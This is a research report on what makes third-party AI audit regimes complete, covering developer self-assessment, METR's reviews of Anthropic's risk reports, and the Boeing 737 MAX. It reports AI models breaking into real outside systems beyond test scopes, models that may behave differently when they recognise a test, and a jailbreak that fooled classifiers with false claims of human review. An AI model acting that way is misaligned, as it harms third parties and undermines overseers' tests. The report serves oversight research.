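# What makes a third-party evaluation and audit regime for AI complete

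## What an AI audit regime is and what completeness means

A third-party audit regime for AI is the arrangement by which people independent of an AI developer check its systems and practices against a standard, report what they find, and make sure the developer corrects any faults. The regime includes the standards, the assessors, their rights of access, their reports and any penalties that follow. Older industries have long had such regimes. In the United States, outside accountants examine the books of listed companies, a public board oversees the accountants, and inspectors visit nursing homes to read clinical records and interview people.

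AI has much less of this. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the case a little in its premise that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that the companies produce or on vendors that they select. But *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes developers as having a good deal of influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. By late 2026 the companies themselves were asking for outside checks. OpenAI backed a bill in Congress to place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and Anthropic and Microsoft had suggested similar ideas. So it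 matters what has to be in place before anyone should rely on an outside verdict.

### The basic terms

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or analyses a property of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Giving a model a thousand hacking tasks and counting how many it completes is an evaluation. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. "Assessment" covers either activity or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party that ends in a conclusion about whether information is accurate or a standard is met. A benchmark score is not an audit because nobody has judged the score against a claim or a standard.

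Certification is a formal statement that a product, system or company meets a standard, while accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an *assessor* is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. For example, an American farm obtains certification that its produce meets the federal organic standard, and the body that inspects the farm must first be accredited. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed thirteen audit schemes, from toy safety to financial statements, and found accreditation in every third-party scheme where the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

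The terms first-party, second-party and third-party come from ordinary auditing practice. In a first-party audit, or self-assessment, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that a supplier has kept to its contract, as when a city tests a face recognition system for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent assessor does the checking, usually against a standard set in advance.

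Raji and colleagues describe third-party auditors as "ostensibly" independent. They argue that if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may look at, and faces few consequences afterwards, the result may work no differently from a first-party audit. From here on, a third-party assessor means one with no stake in the result, which is a stricter test than not being on the company's payroll.

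### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has published a safety framework, the policy document that sets out how it identifies and limits severe risks from its models. In it, the developer promises that the safeguards on its newest model will stop the model from helping outsiders break into computer networks. The steps in this example follow the process that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

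The promise is at least part of the *standard*, and regulation and industry practice may supply the rest. The *assessor* is a firm with security expertise and no other business with the developer, working on terms that let it choose its own methods. It needs more *evidence* than the public product provides, so it asks for the model with and without its safeguards, incident records, and interviews with the people who approved the release. The safeguards stop an attacker who asks outright for help, but not one who spreads the request over several conversations.

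The *finding* is a judgement that the promise is false for this version of the model and this kind of attack. The *report* gives the scope, the reasoning, the recommendations and the assurance level, which is how much confidence the auditors' access and effort justify in the conclusion. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft but has no say over the conclusion. Its board receives the full text, and the public receives a version without instructions for the attack. In the last step, *correction*, the developer rebuilds the safeguard and the auditors try the attack again before closing the matter. If the developer later changes the model enough to undermine the assumptions behind the conclusion, the conclusion lapses.

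Real audits have fallen short at almost every one of these steps. HireVue, which sells software for interviewing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and controlled its scope. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditors reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue's public relations staff handled the announcement, and people had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the results.

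### A thorough audit is not a complete regime

A better audit of HireVue would have examined more, but a single audit, however careful, is not a regime. An audit is thorough if the auditors examined everything within its scope, with enough access and sound methods. A regime is complete if it meets every condition that a reliable and effective check requires, for all the companies it covers and for as long as it runs. A thorough audit can happen without a regime. For example, a company might invite assessors in, dislike their report, and not invite them back. A complete regime will still include some careless audits, so it needs a way to catch them.

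An audit can miss a serious problem because of choices made before it starts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested vendors' face recognition systems, but for years it did not measure differences between demographic groups, so running the same tests more carefully would not have revealed them. The institute measured these differences only after outside researchers pushed it to do so with the Gender Shades audit. Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

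An audit can fail just as badly after the report is written. Audits produce information that other people have to understand and use, according to Diakopoulos's *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026), and they don't guarantee that anyone will. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, has argued that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", citing the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

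### Where the six conditions come from

Several groups have published lists of what a regime needs. Raji and colleagues drew five design features from the audit schemes of other industries: how the regime selects its targets and sets the scope, how independent auditors are, what access and legal protection they have, what professional standards they follow, and what has to happen after an audit. Brundage and colleagues list eight principles for auditing the most capable systems: scope of risks, an organisation-wide perspective, levels of assurance, access, continuous monitoring, independent experts, rigor, and clarity.

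CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview published in September, lists eight factors that third-party assessment needs in order to work. Its companion piece from the same month, CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), opens by warning that a badly built system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

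All this material fits under six conditions. The grouping is this report's synthesis of the three works, none of which divides the subject this way. For CDT, the table lists the problems its staff describe, not the eight factors.

| Condition | Raji and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Problems that CDT staff describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Precise criteria; conduct standards | Rigor; claims, rules and best practice as yardsticks | Little agreement on the key risks |
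| Scope and access | Target selection and scope; auditor privileges | Scope of risks; organisation-wide perspective; access | Scope too narrow to change behaviour |
| Valid and current evidence | Repeated assessments | Rigor; levels of assurance; continuous monitoring | Tests that fail to measure what assessors intend |
| Impartial and competent assessors | Independence; training | Independent experts | Conflicts of interest in internal reviews |
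| Oversight of assessors | Accreditation; an oversight board | A separate proposal for an "auditor of auditors" | Capture by industry |
| Reporting and enforcement | Post-audit actions | Clarity | Testers with no power to change behaviour |

The two lists have different gaps. The five features have no separate heading for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, probably because the schemes they draw on mostly cover financial accounts, farms and hospitals, where that question is less open. The eight principles mostly describe a thorough audit. Outside that list, the paper covers oversight of the auditors in its recommendations to policymakers and mentions the need for strong incentives to comply in one sentence of its introduction.

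*Assessing the Assessments* (2025), by the US privacy group EPIC, sets out the components of an ideal framework for risk assessments. Clear thresholds, specified methods, independent experts, public access and robust enforcement all fit easily within the six conditions, but broad input from the people a system affects has no obvious place. It can go under scope, since those people have views on which harms an audit should look for, but someone could reasonably make it a seventh condition.

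Official bodies have worked on parts of such a list. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *Independent evaluations* that independent audits will need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. The European Commission's AI Office has gone further on criteria for auditors. In July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a scoring system for the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The resulting report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, came out in October and gives the office's current views, which may still change. The proposed checklist has not been adopted and covers only one of the six conditions.

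### Why one weak link matters so much

A small calculation shows why completeness is a property of the whole regime. It gives the probability that an audit leads to the repair of a serious fault in an AI system. Five steps must succeed in order, and each probability below assumes that the previous step succeeded. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from data.

- The fault lies within the scope of the audit: 0.9
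- The auditor has enough access for the fault to be visible: 0.8
- The auditor detects it: 0.7
- The auditor reports it honestly: 0.9
- The developer corrects it: 0.9

The chance of a repair is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41%. The fault therefore goes unrepaired more often than not, even though each step succeeds at least 70% of the time. For a 90% chance of repair, five equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 98% of the time.

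If the probability of correction falls to 0.1, because little happens to a developer that ignores the report, the overall chance of a repair drops to about 4.5%. Better auditing could raise that to only 10%, even if it made the first four steps perfect. In the original chain, perfect detection would raise the chance from 41% to 58%. It therefore helps to identify the weakest step before spending money on improvements.

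The six conditions map onto the chain roughly in order. Standards and scope determine whether the audit covers a fault, and access determines whether assessors can see it. Detection depends on valid evidence and competent assessors, honest reporting depends on impartial assessors, and correction depends on enforcement. Oversight of assessors supports both detection and honest reporting, and has no separate link in the chain.

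The chain leaves out a good deal, and deterrence is probably the biggest omission. Developers who expect an independent review may build stronger safeguards earlier, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and a fault that never arises doesn't show up in a calculation about repairs. So 41% may undersell the regime. (A developer that can ignore reports at no cost has little to be deterred by, though, so deterrence doesn't do much for the 4.5% case.)

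Repeated audits also help. If three audits each had an independent 41% chance of getting the fault repaired, it would be repaired about 79% of the time. But failures tend to repeat. If the scope and access stay the same every year, a fault outside them stays hidden, so three audits would lead to a repair only about 66% of the time, and no number of audits could raise that above 72%. Repetition can also strengthen the last link. Recurring audits showed that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

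The arithmetic also leaves out false alarms, faults that journalists or users find first, and the harm a fault does while it awaits repair. The links are less separate than they look in the list. Raji and colleagues concede that their features may interact, and that access may matter only when the auditor is also independent. An auditor who fears losing a client may not look very hard, which would lower detection as well as honesty.

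### Whether anyone can show that a regime is complete

One fair objection is that nobody can show a regime is complete, because that would require listing every way an AI system might do harm or an auditor might go wrong. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by over a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, sets five conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies and states that the list "is not comprehensive". Another objection is practical. Some people whose comments appear in NTIA's *AI system evaluations* warned that audits can decay into rote checklist compliance, and a list of six conditions could be used in the same way.

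The objection is right that completeness can't be proved, but completeness is still a meaningful standard because finding a gap is far easier than proving there are none. In its letter, the Forum cites AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, as an example of the terms it wants. Within three months, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, had listed gaps in AEF-1. AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires disclosure when a competitor owns the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman regards the Forum's members as captured by the industry, but anyone can check these claims against AEF-1's public text without sharing that view.

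Redrafting can fix gaps like these, but gaps that nobody has thought of are harder to fix and tend to be discovered when they cause harm. For that reason, the national incident reporting system that Raji and colleagues propose seems at least as important as any item on the lists. Outsiders could use it to file complaints about algorithmic systems, which would direct auditors to those systems.

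## What developers' self-assessment can and cannot establish

Frontier AI developers do most of the checking of their own models, and even outside assessors usually start from the developer's tests and documents. What an audit regime must add therefore depends on how far anyone can rely on that internal work alone.

### How a developer assesses itself

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a two-stage process. First, the company's staff test what the model can do. They might ask it about laboratory protocols that matter for making a biological weapon, or set it a "capture the flag" exercise, where it must break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. If the model crosses a threshold in the company's safety framework, staff then add safeguards,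 try to defeat them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

Some developers then publish the argument behind that judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, runs to 186 pages. It covers the company's Claude models as of July 15, including one called Model 2 that only Anthropic's own staff use. The chapter on misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, rests on eight claims. Anthropic separates misalignment that it knows about from two unknown kinds, one that would show up almost everywhere and one that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the remaining risk is a product of three factors:

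*remaining risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop*

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this is an accounting identity, meaning it is true by definition. All the difficulty lies in measuring the factors, which nobody knows how to do. Anthropic estimates them in words, using alignment tests, experience with earlier models and monitoring of internal use. Its claims pointed to a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

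Colleagues who did not write a developer's risk report may review it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) includes an internal review by two other researchers and an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's August 2026 report also contains a review by Claude. The company's leaders decide whether to release a model, and because Anthropic now publishes its risk reports periodically, they can make that decision before the report that discusses the model appears.

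### What insiders see and what they miss

A developer's staff have access that no outsider can match. They can test a model while it is still in training, with or without its safeguards, and read records of what it did in everyday use. In September 2026, Anthropic showed how large a search this access allows. Its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, so the company looked for other cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. By comparison, METR's largest review of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

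The same episode shows what self-assessment can miss. The evaluation partner that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic did not notice until it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. Mowshowitz observed that events at OpenAI had prompted this search, and doubted that Anthropic's routine monitoring would have caught a model going badly wrong. The search also missed a set of transcripts that recorded a fourth break-in. Anthropic found them only in August, before METR had found anything, because it had to assemble material to share with METR.

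In the August report, Anthropic disclosed another gap, which had lasted longer. A problem with its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that this led the company to revise for the worse an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons.

Developers also have a stake in the results of their own assessments. A company that finds its model over a threshold may have to delay it, restrict it or spend money on safeguards while competitors carry on. This can bias an assessment even if nobody lies, because staff decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model and when the evidence is good enough, and each decision leaves room for a convenient choice. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular error came from a blind spot or from self-interest, but the effect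 on someone reading the risk report is much the same.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but disagreed with its reasoning. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over the alignment tests, which may be less informative if a model can recognise that it is being tested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a small survey of staff, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. A negative probably meant that the model could not do the work, in which case the error favoured Anthropic's conclusion. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared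 after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment chapter in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and thought its monitoring looked weaker in light of them than the published evidence suggested.

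The risk might stay low as models improve if good safeguards explain it, but if the explanation is weak capabilities, the risk will probably rise with the next few models. A report whose conclusion is correct in July may then be of little use by December.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing. After its comments, the reviewers made minor changes to their wording and method but kept their conclusions. The review is good evidence about Anthropic's argument but much weaker evidence about its models.

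METR got more access for the chapter on automated research. Bot Mutiny reported that METR staff examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and that METR took no payment. Anthropic publicly claimed in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

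It is harder to settle whether the public claim was false. METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate, so AI's contribution was a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period, so its full effect is larger by an unknown amount. Anthropic's wording can therefore be reconciled with METR's numbers. But it left out the company's own doubt, which was important because a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy was close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic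 risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Rivals and governments as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did, including requests about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude in many of the tests.

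A rival has the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them, so the exchange has some value that an internal review lacks. But both companies took part voluntarily, and the models were already on the market. Anthropic acknowledged that it knew its own models better, which makes the comparisons uneven. Rivals may also share assumptions. If both companies test for the same dangers in much the same way, swapping models will not reveal a danger that neither has thought of.

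The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the company deployed them with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By Anthropic's account in September 2025, the testers got past one version with notes falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. They also disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters did not recognise them, which gave them a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard because patching that one attack would not have been enough. OpenAI gave the UK institute access to unreleased safeguards against biological misuse and received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

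The American institute also found two security flaws in the released version of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the AI could take control of the computer systems available to the agent about half the time. OpenAI's engineers had first thought the flaws were useless because other defences would block an attack, but the institute got past those defences by attacking the software and the AI together. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

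These cases are strong evidence that competent companies miss faults that competent outsiders can find quickly. They don't show how often this happens, because the companies chose which faults to describe. Outside testing can go wrong too. When the UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag exercise, it deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

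### Boeing and the delegated certificate

Boeing's 737 MAX is a harder test of self-assessment, because the Boeing employees who checked it had a legal duty to act for the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. By the time of the MAX, Boeing selected, paid and managed these "authorized representatives". An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that about 1,500 people worked in this system at Boeing and that an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

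The FAA signed the certificate approving the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, but Boeing's representatives had approved much of the work supporting it. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. Each plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that part of the aircraft meets the rules.

The fault lay in flight-control software called MCAS. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward on the wing and tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. Boeing first described it to the FAA as a minor addition to an existing system, designed for rare high-speed conditions and able to move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up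 to 2.5 degrees at a time. A reading from a single sensor could now activate it, and it could act again after the pilots had corrected it.

The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but key engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents that described the change. The company had also asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS.

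A House transportation committee investigation, completed in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Several of Boeing's authorized representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

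Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS.

In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Delegation to Boeing had helped hide the fault before certification, but self-certification alone doesn't explain the later decision to wait, which an independent regulator made despite its own staff's estimate.

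Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and gave those employees an FAA adviser and protection against interference from their managers. Manufacturers now have to disclose important changes to safety-critical systems, and the FAA has to check assumptions about how pilots will react before it can delegate findings on critical design features. These changes addressed gaps in communication between Boeing and the FAA. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing's new arrangements had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against the employees acting for the FAA, but had not eliminated them.

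AI developers' internal assessors have a weaker position than Boeing's representatives had. They usually have no duty to a regulator, and in most places no regulator gives final approval. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the makers of many high-risk systems certify conformity through internal control. Still, flying became very safe during decades when regulators delegated checks to manufacturers, so the MAX doesn't prove that companies can never check themselves. It does show the risk of changes after the first review. If engineers modify a safeguard late and everyone outside the team still has the earlier version in mind, it could fail in much the same way as MCAS.

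### Can outside checks simply supplement the internal ones?

The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessment should complement developers' internal work without replacing it, and can serve three functions. An assessor can *confirm* what the developer did by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design or checking the reasoning from results to conclusion. It can test *robustness* by using different methods, including attacks on the safeguards. It can also *supplement* the developer's staff with expertise they lack.

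METR's reviews of Anthropic's written arguments are mostly confirmation, while the government institutes' attacks on safeguards test robustness. These methods catch different errors. The Forum concedes that a review of a test's design cannot reveal mistakes in how someone ran it. The misconfigured cybersecurity tests contained such a mistake, because Claude had internet access that the design ruled out.

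The weak point in the Forum's account is that developers choose when and how thoroughly their models are checked. Light confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, but that distance is judged by the developer's own tests. If those tests underestimate how close the model is, it gets a light check when it needs a thorough one. External checks that complement self-assessment therefore need some trigger that the developer doesn't control, such as a major release or a serious incident.

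Third-party evaluators also depend on developers more than the word "independent" suggests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 before release, in which OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. If those answers had been wrong, some of that confidence would have been misplaced.

### Can public disclosure replace outside assessment?

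Another option is to let developers assess themselves but require them to publish the evidence. Publication takes few resources and lets any interested critic examine the evidence, not just one selected firm. The public also doesn't have to choose whose private judgement to trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values outside evaluators but argues that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse", because the science of losing control of AI is young and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. In Cotra's view, a field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

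Anthropic's August report gives this argument some support. Mowshowitz went through its reasoning claim by claim using only the public text and objected, among other things, that eight imagined routes to disaster cannot represent all the others. But no member of the public could have found the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" and Anthropic's admission in the private version that two was plausible, because finding it required reading both versions.

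Developers also tend to disclose least where the evidence is most useful. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it did so because the details could speed up other developers. Brinsa reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The case supports the argument by Brundage and colleagues that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

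It also bears out Cotra's worry. Readers of the November assessment have to take METR's word for a good deal, which METR itself regretted. Confidential evidence goes unexamined unless an outside assessor sees it, but if developers disclose nothing, the public has to trust the assessor instead of the developer. Developers should publish what they safely can and let outsiders examine the rest, with a public account of what was redacted. METR provided such an account, which let readers know how much they were missing.

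### Which claims can stand alone

Self-assessment is most credible when a developer reports bad news about itself. When Anthropic reports that its models broke into other people's systems, or that a filter had a gap for eleven months, it has little reason to invent the problem. Such admissions can still understate a problem, and they don't show that nothing else is wrong. Mowshowitz welcomed the August report presuming that Anthropic was not leaving out the worst.

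A developer can also establish by itself that a model *has* an ability, because one well-documented success is enough. Its results on a released model are fairly trustworthy too if it publishes its method, since anyone with access to the model can rerun the test and expose a false result.

Claims that something is absent are much harder to support. "The model cannot help make a weapon", "the safeguards will hold" and "we have not crossed our threshold" all depend on how hard somebody looked, and the developer doing the looking benefits from finding nothing. A reader can provisionally accept such a claim when the model is far weaker than others already in wide use, because public use has in effect tested it. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly for this reason, since the model had been public for months without any sign that it could automate a key field of research. Public use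 cannot test a model that stays inside the company, like Anthropic's Model 2. METR neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so even its November assessment relied on the company's records of what those models could do.

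## Shared standards: what an AI developer is audited against

A shared standard specifies in advance how hard evaluators must look for a dangerous ability and what result counts as a failure. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that no set of audit criteria for frontier AI was universally accepted or detailed enough to use.

Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028 under a law that mentions "generally accepted auditing standards". *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the complaint that the law describes a profession that does not exist. On December 6, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies set January dates for control standards, so on that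 timetable they will pick their auditors before the standards are due.

### Three kinds of standard

People use "standard" for rules about three different things. A *system standard* sets out what an AI system must or must not do, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. A *management standard* covers how the developer handles risk, for example by requiring a named executive to read the test results before approving a release. An *audit standard* governs the auditors' own work, including how they choose tests and what they must disclose. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) draws much the same distinction between rules for systems, vendors and audits.

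A developer can meet a management standard and still release a dangerous model. An auditor can also fully comply with an audit standard while applying a test so easy that every model passes. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that few evaluation resources address both how people build and deploy an AI system and what the system then does. Readers of an audit report need to know which kind of standard the developer has met.

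### What makes a criterion auditable

A criterion is a single requirement within a standard. It is auditable if two competent auditors with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. That takes five things:

- A defined object: the exact version of the model, with its tools and safeguards, or the exact company process. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would confine each finding to the version and uses that the assessors examined, and require a new review after an update.
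- A rule for measurement or evidence, so that the auditor knows which test to run or which records to read, and how much of either is enough.
- A threshold that separates a pass from a failure.
- A version date, which shows what the criterion's writers could have known about.
- An owner, meaning a body with the job of updating the criterion when it stops working.

Developers' published promises often lack several of these. An invented but typical example is "We test for dangerous cyber capability before release." A developer could keep this promise by giving the model ten hacking questions the night before launch, and could still launch if the model answered all of them correctly, because the promise is only to test.

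### Rewriting the promise step by step

The criterion should name two versions of the model to test. Testing it with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer can get from it, and testing it without them shows what an attacker could get by defeating them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, asks for both a version as close as possible to the one the public will use and one without safety filters or safety training. The criterion should also replace "before release" with "before anyone uses the model for work other than testing it", to cover a model that the company never releases and only its staff use, like Anthropic's Model 2.

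A standard has to define "dangerous cyber capability" as something an auditor can observe. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists "advanced cyber threats" among the dangers developers test for, but that is only a category. An auditor could observe, for example, whether a model takes control of a simulated company network it has never seen before, with no human help.

The criterion should specify how many attempts the model gets, along with its tools and its budget of time and computing power. Suppose the model can take over the network one time in ten, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five attempts, 12% for twenty and just under 1% for 44. A developer that stopped after five could truthfully report that the model had never succeeded, although a real attacker could keep trying.

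The threshold could be a single success in 44 attempts. This is strict, because a model that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts would still cross it about 36% of the time. Someone has to judge whether that counts as a false alarm, since it can't be calculated. The criterion must also state what happens when a model crosses the threshold, or the developer has promised only to run a test.

With a date and an owner added, the promise might read:

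> Assessors test each new or materially changed model before anyone uses it for work other than testing. They give the version without safeguards 44 attempts to take control of a private simulated company network, with its full set of tools and a fixed budget. If any attempt succeeds, the developer withholds the model until the version with safeguards passes the separate safeguard criterion. This is version 1 of the criterion, dated December 2026, and the standards body will review it by June 2027.

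The numbers are illustrative, and "materially changed" still needs a definition. But an auditor could find that a developer had broken this promise, which was almost impossible with the original.

Some promises are hard to treat this way. A developer might pledge never to release a model that would deceive its overseers, but nobody can reliably measure that. Kalkar and colleagues recommend separating criteria that assessors can already check from those that still lack a dependable method, and having assessors disclose when a question is in the second group. Otherwise an auditor may feel pressure to give a verdict on something nobody knows how to test.

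### Auditing a developer against its own safety framework

Without shared criteria, the obvious standard is the developer's own safety framework. The "confirmatory" assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes use this framework. But this means the audited company wrote the criteria, and a weak framework is easy to pass.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these documents on a common scale, gave one framework 25% for having third parties replicate its evaluations. The developer had promised to work with outsiders on testing its safeguards if it judged that a deployment warranted this and if high-quality testing was available. An auditor could find a breach only if both conditions were met and the developer then failed to work with outside testers, so a developer that never judged outside testing to be warranted would pass every year.

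Auditing a company against its own commitments can reward vagueness. A company that promises "appropriate testing" can keep its commitment by running five tests, while one that promises forty specific tests breaks its commitment if it runs thirty-nine. The results are also hard to compare, because each company sets its own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, out of twenty that had signed commitments to produce them. Passing an audit against one of these policies is weak evidence of how the company would fare against another.

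Still, an audit against the developer's own framework is valuable because it can expose broken promises. METR needed only Anthropic's own policy to question whether the July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. A framework may also contain more detail about a developer's particular models than any general standard could, and a company can't easily dismiss a requirement as unreasonable after publicly promising to meet it.

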